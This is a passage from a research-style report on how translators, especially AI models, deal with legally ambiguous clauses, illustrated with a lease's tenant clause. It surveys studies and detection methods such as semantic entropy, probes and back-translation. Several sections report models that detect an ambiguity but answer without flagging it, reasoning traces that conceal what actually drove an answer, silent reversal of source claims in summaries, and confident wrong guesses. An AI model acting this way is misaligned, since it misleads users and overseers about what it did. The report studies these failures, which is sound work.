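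This unease is about additions that a reader can't tell apart from the original, and it applies to silent resolution as well. "Approuvés" reflects the translator's decision but looks exactly like the parties' own. A note in the margin also adds to the text, but the reader knows who wrote it.

A fluent translation can mislead even when each word is defensible. A clause in a Danish will might be translated closely as "I hereby decide, that my daughter shall inherit X". The usual English wording, "I devise and bequeath X to my daughter", reads far better, but Hjort-Pedersen explains that it leads English lawyers to assume English inheritance rules, under which people can generally leave their property to whomever they like. Danish law restricts that freedom. The awkward version at least gives the lawyer a reason to ask which law applies.

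Translation scholars have proposed, controversially, that translators in general tend to spell things out, simplify and resolve ambiguities. If so, translators are inclined to make a text smoother and more definite even before a client asks them to.

Faithfulness and fluency conflict less often than people in this debate suggest. "Ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur" is a little heavy, but it is normal legal French and allows both readings. Where grammar forces a choice, the translator can write a fluent sentence and flag the ambiguity in a note. Readability is therefore a good reason to put one clean reading in the main text. It justifies leaving out notes only to the extent that they make the document harder to use, which depends on how many there are.

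### Whether the purpose decides

Skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "aim", offers a more radical defence of choosing. The German scholar Hans Vermeer argued that a translation's function in its new setting determines how to write it. The same source text can therefore have several correct translations that differ in form and even in substance. On this view, the translator should first ask what the French lease is for. Matching every reading of the English is only one possible aim.

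Vermeer argued that the translator of an insurance contract, for example, should write the standard formulas of the target language if the parties will use the translation in practice, but imitate those of the source if it will serve as evidence in court. Šarcevic objects that this rule is too simple to be safe, because the suitability of the target language's formulas depends on the law governing the contract. A French lease for everyday use may still be subject to English law, and a standard French formula could then suggest rights that the tenant does not have.

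She also points out that an authenticated translation of a statute has the same function everywhere, which is to be the law. Function alone therefore can't explain why Canadian translators have wide stylistic freedom in the French text while Swiss translators keep their three versions as closely matched as possible.

Others have been more open to functionalism. Garzone asks in the subtitle of *Legal Translation and Functionalist Approaches* whether the two are a contradiction in terms, and Harvey counts her among those who want legal translation to adopt it. Harvey adds that a text's function depends on the reader. The same statute binds one citizen and informs another who is thinking of starting a company.

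The reader's purpose can justify resolving ambiguity silently. Someone who pastes in a forty-page lease and asks whether it allows pets doesn't need a note about an ambiguous clause on boilers. Someone who wants a rough version to decide whether to hire a lawyer may be content with the likelier reading of each ambiguous passage.

But a translator can rely only on a purpose it knows. The Danish translators complained that purposes changed after delivery, and a chatbot given a lease and told to "translate this" usually knows less than they did. If the purpose is to tell the tenant what he has to pay, a translation that hides the dispute over those payments does not serve that purpose well.

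### When the translator is an AI model

Human translators have resolved ambiguities silently for as long as there have been translations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when language models do it. People can send a huge range of questions to the same system at almost no cost, so a tendency in the model can affect a great many answers. Users tend to treat its polished answer as final, whereas they might treat a person's answer as one opinion to consider. And a model's answer typically lacks the known procedure, identifiable author and way to appeal that usually exist when an institution settles a meaning.

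All three apply to the lease. A popular model that routinely reads a trailing modifier as covering the whole list affects leases in every city where people use it, while a human translator with the same habit affects only her own clients. If competing models read the modifier the same way, a tenant who checks one translation against another will find that they agree, and may conclude that the English was clear.

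A translator's choice of meaning can also become the accepted one. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors give the example of a literary translation in which a model replaces a phrase that has several layers of meaning with one fixed expression, which later editions repeat. Legal translators often reuse earlier wording, so standard clauses seem at least as vulnerable to this.

Accountability is the clearest difference between a chatbot and a professional translator. A sworn translator in Poland takes an oath, has a statutory duty of diligence and impartiality, and can be disciplined, while a chatbot has no licence to lose. A person who certifies a chatbot's translation becomes answerable for it, but may not know that the chatbot chose between possible meanings.

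Scale also has benefits, which the paper discusses less. A developer can correct a model's habit of silently resolving ambiguities for all its users at once, whereas nobody can retrain every human translator who resolves them without noticing. A tenant can also ask a chatbot at any hour, for free, whether a clause has another meaning, but he first has to suspect that it might.

Gur-Arieh and her colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that doing so is not always harmful. Their conceptual work classifies and illustrates the harms but doesn't measure how often they occur.

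### Whether a strong model is the best reader available

The best argument for letting a model choose the meaning is that it may interpret legal texts better than anyone else the tenant can consult, since he probably has no lawyer. A model trained on vast numbers of contracts and judgments might predict fairly accurately how a court would read the clause, and a translation that gives only that reading would usually give him an accurate, usable account of his legal position.

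Some judges have taken seriously the idea of using AI to interpret legal language. In an insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", after dictionaries failed to give him a satisfactory answer. In a later case, he asked three chatbots, ten times each, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained".

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a whole appeal to decide, repeating an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent favoured upholding his conviction. The judges gave precedent less weight than they should have and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done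 in the same experiment. Tests on many other models largely confirmed the result. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge, because departing from a rule may sometimes be part of judging well.

The experiment is good evidence that models can apply a rule consistently, but a translator has the different task of recognising that the text supports two rules. Posner and Saran's review of earlier research includes a closer case, in which several models interpreted the words "other affiliates" in a royalty agreement. The models read the words as covering companies that became affiliates after the parties signed. Whether to include those companies was a central point in the dispute, and it is the same sort of question as whether "the landlord" includes a later owner. A translation that silently adopted the models' answer would have favoured one party.

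Studies of whether models answer consistently are less encouraging. Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be if certain conditions were met. When they told the model that its answer was wrong, it changed its answer, and it gave the new one when they asked the original question again.

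Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report these results in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* and explain that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so identical questions can get different answers. In their own test, slight and apparently neutral changes to a question could reverse a small open model's judgement about ordinary meaning. They present this as a demonstration of a risk, which larger models may or may not share.

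None of the 100 trampoline answers was a flat no, so the model was more consistent than the three categories may suggest. Still, an insurer's duty to pay could depend on whether the answer is "yes" or "yes, if". A user who requests one translation sees only one of the versions the model might produce, so two tenants in the same building could paste in the same lease and receive French versions that give them different duties.

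Scher tested whether a model could distinguish ambiguous text from clear text. He took eight cases from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit and measured GPT-4 Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Its results differed from the court's in half of the cases. Eight cases is a very small sample, and random guessing would have done as well on average. The court is also an imperfect standard, because judges differ about how clear a text has to be before they call it unambiguous. Scher quotes Justice Kagan's remark that some people find things clear where others see "a lot of question marks".

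GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Today's models are far stronger, and their readings are probably more accurate and may well be more stable. This weakens any argument against silent resolution that rests on the models' mistakes. It does not weaken the argument about authority, because even a model that predicted judges' decisions perfectly would not have been appointed to make them.

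Better models may even make silence harder to defend. A better model is more likely to detect both readings of the tenant clause, and can predict which one a court would adopt and explain why. That prediction is useful to the tenant as long as he knows it is a prediction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly criticize the trampoline question because asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer, and there may not be one, however capable the model is. Waldon and colleagues also advise judges not to ask chatbots directly for the meaning, but think chatbots can help find arguments about meaning that a judge has overlooked.

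### What Anthropic's constitution implies

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Claude is meant to be of real help to its users and society without doing anything "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic compares this to a person with good values who is also extremely good at their job.

Applying these aims to the lease requires inference. Suppose the model identifies both readings but delivers "approuvés" without a note. Letting the tenant assume, as he naturally will, that the English has the same meaning comes close to deception, unless he asked only for a rough version. If the model missed the second reading, it hasn't deceived him, but it has fallen short of being extremely good at the job, because a careful legal translator would have seen the problem.

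A request for a text without notes seems easy to reconcile with both aims, because the model can leave the notes out of the French and mention the ambiguity in its reply to the user. A harder case is a landlord who asks for the French version that favours him and plans to give it to a tenant who reads no English. Writing "approuvées" would help the landlord but mislead the tenant about what he was signing. Anthropic's concern for society as well as the user suggests that the model should not do this without disclosure.

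The words of such a document are themselves open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that developers who train a model on broad principles leave it to choose among several reasonable interpretations of terms such as "harmful". "Deceptive" presents the same difficulty. One reader might apply it only to false statements, and another to any translation that omits a reading the model found.

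## What AI translators do with ambiguous text today

How an AI translator handles the tenant clause depends on whether it picks the right reading when the context settles the meaning, whether it detects when the context does not, and whether it then flags the ambiguity to the reader. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might never confuse building works with a factory but still miss the second reading of the clause.

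No published study appears to have tested whether a model points out that a legal passage has two readings when a user asks only for a translation. Bajčić and Golenko (2024), in *Applying Large Language Models in Legal Translation*, searched two large citation databases and found little work of any kind on language models in legal translation. No one seems to have published ambiguity tests on the strongest models of late 2026 either. Even *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, from November 2026, uses open translation models built on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The evidence on whether models tell readers about ambiguity therefore comes from other tasks, and mostly from older models.

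### Choosing the meaning when the context settles it

The study closest to legal practice comes from South Tyrol, an Italian province where Italian and German are both official languages. Some Italian legal terms have two unrelated meanings there, each with its own German term. "Procedura concorsuale", for example, means insolvency proceedings ("Insolvenzverfahren") in one branch of law and an open competitive examination ("Wettbewerbsverfahren") in another.

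*Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, 2026) tested how several models translate 250 Italian sentences containing such terms. The sentences come from the LegISTyr test set, which has five examples for each meaning. A translation counted as correct if it contained the right German term. Some of the models could generate a reasoning trace, which is text written before the answer, and the researchers varied its length.

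| Model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 78.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 73.6% | 61.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 85.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 64.8%. Longer reasoning improved scores, although Qwen3 Plus did worse with a very short reasoning trace than with none. The best model still chose the wrong term in about one sentence in eight.

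These figures measure only how well models resolve ambiguity. Each test sentence was designed to contain enough context to settle the meaning, so there was nothing to flag. The prompt also listed the candidate German terms, which made the task easier than ordinary translation, where nobody points out which term has two meanings. Finally, the prompt required the model to output only the translation "without any explanation", so adding a note would have broken the instructions.

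The reasoning traces are more revealing than the scores. Di Natale and her colleagues read those of Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, because most commercial developers hide their models' traces. The models usually identified the right branch of law from the context, but often gave a generic reason for their choice of word. In one trace, the model chose "Preis" for an award "since it's more common". Frequency is a poor guide in South Tyrol, where the correct term may be rare elsewhere in the German-speaking world. It would also be a poor guide to the tenant clause, because what such clauses usually mean in other leases does not settle what these two parties agreed.

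In one case, DeepSeek-R1 could not tell from the context whether to translate "locatario" as "Mieter", a tenant under a tenancy agreement, or "Bestandnehmer", the South Tyrolean term for a lessee in general. It guessed that "Bestandnehmer" was the local word because that term seemed less frequent. It then left the other party as "Vermieter", the counterpart of "Mieter". Its doubt about who the parties were appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the German sentence.

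### Translating people whose gender the source leaves open

Studies of gender in translation come closer to real ambiguity, because the translation often specifies something the source leaves open. Finnish uses "hän" for both "he" and "she", so a Finnish sentence about a duke and duchess on tour can mention that one of them likes photography without revealing which. A translator that writes "he likes photography" has silently picked the duke.

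That sentence is one of 3,950 that *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) used to test translation into English from six languages without grammatical gender. Some of the sentences contain a clue to the right pronoun. For example, if Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the pronoun should be "she". GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of these. In sentences without a clue, like the one about the duke, it still wrote "he" 50% of the time and "she" 32%. Google Translate wrote "he" in 68% and "she" in 29%.

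GPT-4 resolved pronouns well when the sentence contained a clue, but it usually failed to leave them open when there was none. English has natural ways to leave the pronoun open, such as "one of them likes photography." Zahraei and Emami accepted "one" as neutral but treated "they" as referring to both people. GPT-4 wrote "one" in 2% of the sentences without a clue and "they" in 14%, so even if both count as neutral, only about one in six of these translations was neutral.

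This test used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and sentences averaging about 13 words. The researchers also trained an older and much smaller translation model, mBART-50, on examples from their set. It then used neutral pronouns 93% of the time on test sentences that invited a stereotype but gave no clue to gender, though its general translation quality fell somewhat. Developers can therefore change a model's tendency to pick a gender.

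Newer systems behave similarly when the target language does require a gender. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 sentences about people's occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. Every system, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics, yet the systems made them masculine about 25 times as often as men's share of the job would predict. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) found the same preference in two older models translating from English into Italian.

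Choosing a masculine noun is a mild form of silent resolution, because Spanish and French also use the masculine for people in general. "Le locataire" in a lease also binds a woman who signs it. Picking the duke over the duchess is more serious, because if the sentence were about which of them had to pay the rent, the choice of pronoun would determine who owed the money.

### Noticing that a sentence has two structures

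The tenant clause is ambiguous because its words can be grouped in more than one way. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of ambiguity with 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous. They cover 18 grammatical patterns. One pattern resembles the tenant clause and includes a phrase that can mean either the screen and casing of a mobile phone, or the phone's screen and some separate casing.

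The researchers first asked 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, whether each item was ambiguous. The models were right between 43% and 63% of the time, while answering "no" to everything would have scored 58%. These scores probably understate what the models could do, because they had to answer in one word. Asking them to reason step by step made their answers more balanced, but they still made many mistakes. Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces show three kinds of mistakes.

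- It sometimes missed the second reading completely. It took one phrase to mean "the gardener who tends the garden" and found no alternative, although the phrase can also be an instruction to take care of the garden's gardener.
- It sometimes found doubt of the wrong kind. It called a sentence about "scientific evidence" ambiguous because people may understand that concept differently, which is closer to vagueness.
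- It sometimes found both readings and then dropped one. It saw that a phrase could mean "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", decided that the first was more likely, and concluded that the phrase was not ambiguous.

Dropping the less likely reading of an ambiguous passage is the most worrying mistake a legal translator can make. A party to a contract can have a good argument for the less natural reading, and a reader cannot consider that argument if the translation leaves the reading out.

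Mo and colleagues then had models from the Qwen family translate each item into English 50 times. They grouped the translations by meaning and calculated the "semantic entropy" of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the translations. The entropy is zero if all 50 translations have the same meaning and about 0.69 if they divide equally between two meanings.

The researchers compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Instruction tuning cut the entropy sharply, for example from 1.53 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B. One Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat", and the models translated it as follows. (The base models' remaining translations were poor or had some other meaning.)

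| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 100% |

Each of the two instruction-tuned models gives the same meaning every time, but their meanings contradict each other. A user who repeated the request to either model might reasonably conclude that the Chinese was clear. The base models' translations vary, which could help a developer detect ambiguities. But each translation still gives one meaning without comment, so someone who reads only one is no better informed.

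Low entropy does not always mean that a translation has lost a reading. Some ambiguous pronouns pass directly into English, so 50 identical translations may all preserve the doubt. The items are also very short, at about seven characters on average, and a full document would settle many of them. And the prompt for translation ended with an opening quotation mark for the model to continue from, which left no natural place for a note. The study is good evidence that these models settle on one reading, but it did not give them a fair chance to flag. (A similar loss occurs with a famous Latin oracle in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), where most models keep only one of its two meanings in German.)

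### Noticing an ambiguity and saying nothing

Question answering offers better evidence on whether models mention an ambiguity they can recognise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no date. The models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but nearly always gave an answer when asked for one. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Every model that asked for clarification at all was less likely to do so when given relevant Wikipedia passages, even though the passages did not reveal what the user had meant.

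If translation works the same way, a model could explain both readings of the tenant clause when asked and still deliver "approuvés" without mentioning the ambiguity. This inference needs caution, partly because the newest model that Su and Cardie tested was GPT-4.1. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at detecting ambiguity came from a tendency to give that answer. And the researchers sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no separate category for an answer that sets out several meanings, so their result is better evidence about whether models ask about an ambiguity than about whether they flag it.

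People often don't mention ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person gives another building instructions, and finds that the builders rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording. But a builder who guesses wrong is usually told within the next few turns, while a tenant who receives a finished lease may not learn of a wrong guess until the landlord's lawyer raises it.

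Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, sometimes departs from its source when summarising. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document in each pair made a claim that models generally accept, and the other contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised nearly all of the first kind but only 67% of the second. Across the models tested, the difference almost disappeared on subjects where they had no firm belief.

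Not all of these departures were silent. On documents that touched on safety or social bias, Claude refused to summarise 47% of the contradicting versions and silently reversed the claim in only 1%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed it in 47%. The researchers did not test translation. The result would matter more for a contract term that a model considers unfair or unlawful than for a clause about boilers, which gives a model little to disagree with.

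They tried to fix the problem by telling the models to report the source without adding any knowledge or opinion of their own. This helped most of the models but made five of the fifteen less faithful. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which the new instruction ruled out. Translation software and tests like the South Tyrol one commonly include an instruction to output "only the translation", which could suppress ambiguity flags in the same way.

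### Whether the reasoning reveals the choice

Users of some models can read the reasoning trace, which may reveal a reading that the translation leaves out. A trace that lists both readings of the tenant clause shows that the model found them. But traces often omit what influenced an answer, so a trace that mentions only one reading is weak evidence that the other had no influence.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint influenced a model's answer in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues found something similar in summaries. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its trace was most often about the summary's structure or style, and never about whether the claim was true.

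*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a different test, which removes one step from a reasoning trace and checks whether the answer changes. In most of the general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time. The removed steps may have been unnecessary, since some tasks were as easy as judging whether a film review was positive. With OpenAI's o4-mini, however, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks.

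The South Tyrol traces need the same caution. In some, the model wrote about checking a legal dictionary or the Italian Civil Code, although in others it wrote that it had no access to outside sources. It may have chosen "Preis" because the word was "more common", or that reason may only have been a plausible thing to write before the answer. In any case, a tenant who receives a French lease as a document doesn't receive the trace.

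### Guessing at facts

The most recent figures on how models handle doubt concern factual questions. The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know.

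When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to guess wrong on a difficult question than to answer it correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Doubt about a fact differs from ambiguity in a text. A factual question has one correct answer, so enough knowledge would remove the doubt. The tenant clause would still have two readings, however much knowledge of English or property law a model had. An ideal translator would be certain that both readings exist, and it would have to state them instead of writing "I don't know." AA-Omniscience never requires this. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it revised the questions it found ambiguous, because ambiguity is a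 defect in a test of knowledge.

The rates show that even a leading model often gives a definite answer when it should admit doubt. They also show that this rate can fall a long way from one model to the next, so it is not a fixed feature of language models. But they do not show that GPT-6 Astra would flag the tenant clause more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that has learned to decline questions it cannot answer may still fail to flag an ambiguous sentence that it can translate fluently.

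The inference is stronger when a translator does not know a term. If a model has never learned what "dilapidations" means in an English lease, it is uncertain about a fact, and a habit of guessing could easily lead it to write the wrong French term without indicating any doubt.

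## How to find the ambiguities in a source text

Models seldom flag ambiguities unprompted, so a translation system needs a separate step to find them. Several methods exist, and they miss different ambiguities. Researchers have tested them mostly on questions and short sentences, not on legal documents.

Many of these tests measure AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen ambiguous item as more doubtful than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

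### Asking the model to list the readings

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a passage is ambiguous. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues tried this in *Trick or Neat* (2025) with 1,529 English sentences, many of them variants of a few originals. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person may have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps both readings, but changing it to "book" leaves only one, because a book can't be used to see someone. Four models of about 7 billion parameters judged the syntactic examples correctly only 36% to 53% of the time. Gemma scored highest, but it answered yes to almost everything.

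It is better to ask the model to list the possible readings of a passage than to ask whether the passage is ambiguous, because the model can answer yes or no without working out any readings. It is also better to ask before translating the passage into French, because a translation can favour one reading.

1. Give the model the whole lease and mark the clause, because a definition elsewhere may settle the meaning.
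2. Ask it to write each possible meaning as a separate sentence, including the less likely ones.
3. Merge the sentences that say the same thing.
4. Ask for the translation only when the list is complete.

For the tenant clause, the list should contain "The tenant pays only for works and inspections that the landlord has approved" and "The tenant pays for all works, and for inspections that the landlord has approved".

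*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) tested a similar procedure on ambiguous questions. A model wrote out possible clarifications of each question, merged the equivalent ones and estimated how likely each remaining meaning was. This scored 0.633 on average. The best older method, which also answers every clarified question and compares the answers, scored 0.609 and needed far more computation.

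One of their test sets includes questions where it is unclear what a modifier attaches to, as in the tenant clause. On that set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.615 with the full procedure and 0.582 when it simply reported how ambiguous the question was. The merging step matters, since counting the clarifications without merging them scored 0.527, barely better than guessing.

These scores are modest. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that a model may leave out a reading, invent one, or fail to separate two that only a specialist would distinguish. The last problem is likely to be common in law. The instructions should also define ambiguity. Mo and colleagues found that their models often confused it with other kinds of doubt, and they suggest that a more precise definition could help.

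### Sampling many translations

Another method is to have the model translate the same clause many times and see whether the meaning changes. The usual measure is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. Two outputs belong to the same group if each implies the other. The entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the translations. Mo and colleagues applied this measure to their 50 translations of each Chinese sentence.

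Suppose that 17 of 20 French versions of the tenant clause use "approuvés" and 3 use "approuvées". The shares are 0.85 and 0.15, so

*H* = −(0.85 × log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 × log₂ 0.15) ≈ 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61 bits.

An even split would give 1 bit, so 0.61 means the model usually produces one reading but sometimes the other. The three minority versions are more useful than the number because they show a reviewer the second reading.

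Grouping is the hard part, since the two French versions differ by one letter. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the measure, hand-checked its automatic grouping of answers to questions and found it right at least 92% of the time. But Mo and colleagues found that such tools worked poorly on translations like "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". They had GPT-4.1 compare 200,000 pairs of translations and trained a new classifier on its judgements.

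Entropy also misses an ambiguity that the translations preserve, as with the Chinese pronouns. If all 20 versions used "ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur", the entropy would be zero.

### Why 20 identical samples prove little

All 20 versions might use "approuvés" by chance. If a model writes "approuvées" 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that none of the 20 versions will contain it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Taking more samples reduces this risk.

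More samples do not help if the model is consistently biased. A model that always applies a trailing modifier to the whole list will write "approuvés" in every sample. Entropy measures how much the model's output varies, so it can be low even when the English has two readings. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

Mo and colleagues tested a Chinese sentence that can mean either that somebody protects the weak or that the weak protect somebody. Base models generally vary more than instruction-tuned ones, but two Qwen3 base models gave the first meaning in all 50 translations. The researchers attribute this to how much more often people write about protecting the weak.

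High entropy is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be a term the model handles poorly, such as "dilapidations", rather than ambiguity. In the Chinese study, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had an average entropy of 0.44 on ambiguous items and 0.38 on clear ones, using natural logarithms. The tenant clause in the worked example has an entropy of 0.42 in the same units, which is between the two averages. No threshold would reliably separate the ambiguous items from the clear ones.

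Some researchers try to expose hidden readings by having a model rephrase the input before sampling. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that this can remove the ambiguity, because the model has to interpret the text to rephrase it. For example, it might rewrite the tenant clause as "approved works and approved inspections". Chen, Liu and colleagues instead make small changes by fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding a short opening phrase, and measure how much the answers vary across all the versions. The table gives average AUROC scores on four sets of questions, two of them about images.

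| Method | Qwen models | Llama and InternVL models | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 0.488 | 0.531 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.540 |
| Small changes by fixed rules | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.635 |

Small changes work best, but they still leave many errors. In translation, even a synonym can hide which reading the model chose. If "checks" replaced "inspections", the French would probably use "contrôles", which is masculine, and "approuvés" would then fit both readings.

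### Measuring doubt at the word that forces the choice

Most differences between translations don't affect the tenant's duties. If a developer knows that the ending of "approuvé" decides the meaning, the system can measure uncertainty at that word alone. It can sample translations and count the endings, or read the model's probability for each ending. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 give the same 0.61 bits of entropy as the sampled versions.

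This works only if the model is less certain when the source leaves the choice open. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". French needs a gender for the mechanic, which "they" does not supply. Matching sentences used "he" or "she" to specify the gender. The study drew 128 translations of each sentence from older, specialised translation systems and measured how much the meaning varied. The table shows the results for one system, OPUS-MT.

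| Target language | Gender clear | Gender ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 |

The Spanish and French translations varied less when the gender was ambiguous, but a detector that looks for variation relies on them varying more. In the mechanic sentence, for example, OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns when the pronoun was "they". When it was "she", the French versions included both genders, because the pronoun conflicted with the stereotype of a male mechanic. The detector would therefore have flagged the clear sentence and missed the ambiguous one.

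Reducing the bias did not always restore the missing uncertainty. After the researchers applied a standard correction, the Ukrainian system switched from masculine to feminine nouns for the ambiguous mechanic, so it still favored one gender.

A bias toward masculine forms could also distort the result for the tenant clause, because the model may write "approuvés" even if it doesn't interpret the approval as covering the works. A developer can check for this with a sentence in which only the inspections need approval, such as "The tenant shall pay for all works, approved or not, and for inspections that the landlord has approved". If the model still uses a masculine participle for the inspections, its endings are a poor guide to how it interpreted the clause.

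### Translating back

Users who cannot read the target language often check a translation by translating it back. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024) turned this into an early method for detecting ambiguity. According to Mo and colleagues, it compares the internal representations of the original sentence and its back-translation, on the theory that an ambiguous sentence has several plausible translations with different meanings.

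The tenant clause shows a serious weakness in comparing the wording alone. "Les travaux et les inspections approuvés par le bailleur" naturally translates back into English as "the works and inspections approved by the landlord". The version with "approuvées" produces the same English, because English participles have no gender. Both appear to match the source perfectly, although the two French versions give the tenant different duties. "Chicken" has the same problem, because it becomes "Huhn" in German and then "chicken" again in English. A better check is to give a second model only the French and ask it to explain in English who pays for what.

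Back-translation is better at finding large errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test on English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. The amount of Pali wording lost in back-translation identified major errors with an AUROC of 0.824, but the sample contained an unusually large number of risky passages, which made the task easier. An old objection to back-translation is that errors can cancel out, and *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark based on round trips, acknowledges that it cannot rule this out.

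Training the back-translator on familiar documents can make this worse. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, for example by weakening "must" to "should", and used a small language model to translate the manuals back into English. Before the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals, its back-translations revealed 94% of the weakened obligations. After training, they revealed only 30%, although its translation quality scores had risen. The model had learned what the English manuals normally contain and often restored the original "must". A law firm that trains a model on its own standard leases could have the same problem.

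### Reading the model's internal states

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while processing text. A developer trains the probe on sentences labelled ambiguous or clear, then uses it to classify new ones without having to ask the model whether they are ambiguous.

Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. Probes that used the model's state at the last noun or the final punctuation mark reached about 90% accuracy or more, much higher than the models' own answers. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity that they do not use.

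This test is too narrow to establish that much. The ambiguous variants tend to end with something people see through, such as binoculars, and the clear ones with another object. A probe could therefore do well by recognising optical instruments without detecting ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) gives broader support because, in each model, the same few neurons distinguished ambiguous from clear questions in two datasets. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that newer Qwen models represent the type of ambiguity in a financial question but do not act on it.

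None of these studies tested statutes or contracts. A probe also requires access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots normally lack, and it produces only a score, not a list of the possible readings. Probes may be most useful for scanning a long document with little compute, to select clauses for which the model should then list the readings.

### Comparing existing language versions

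Treaties and EU laws often exist in several languages before an AI model translates them. A reviewer can align the versions, write down the readings that each allows and examine every passage where the readings differ. If an earlier translator had to choose between readings, the difference may reveal an ambiguity that someone working from one version would miss. In the data protection directive, for example, comparing the English and French versions would draw attention to the word "excessive".

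The method can't find an ambiguity that all the versions share, and many contracts have only one version. A difference may also be a translation error, like the Dutch rule about chains for calves, so the reviewer has to check whether the source text supports both meanings.

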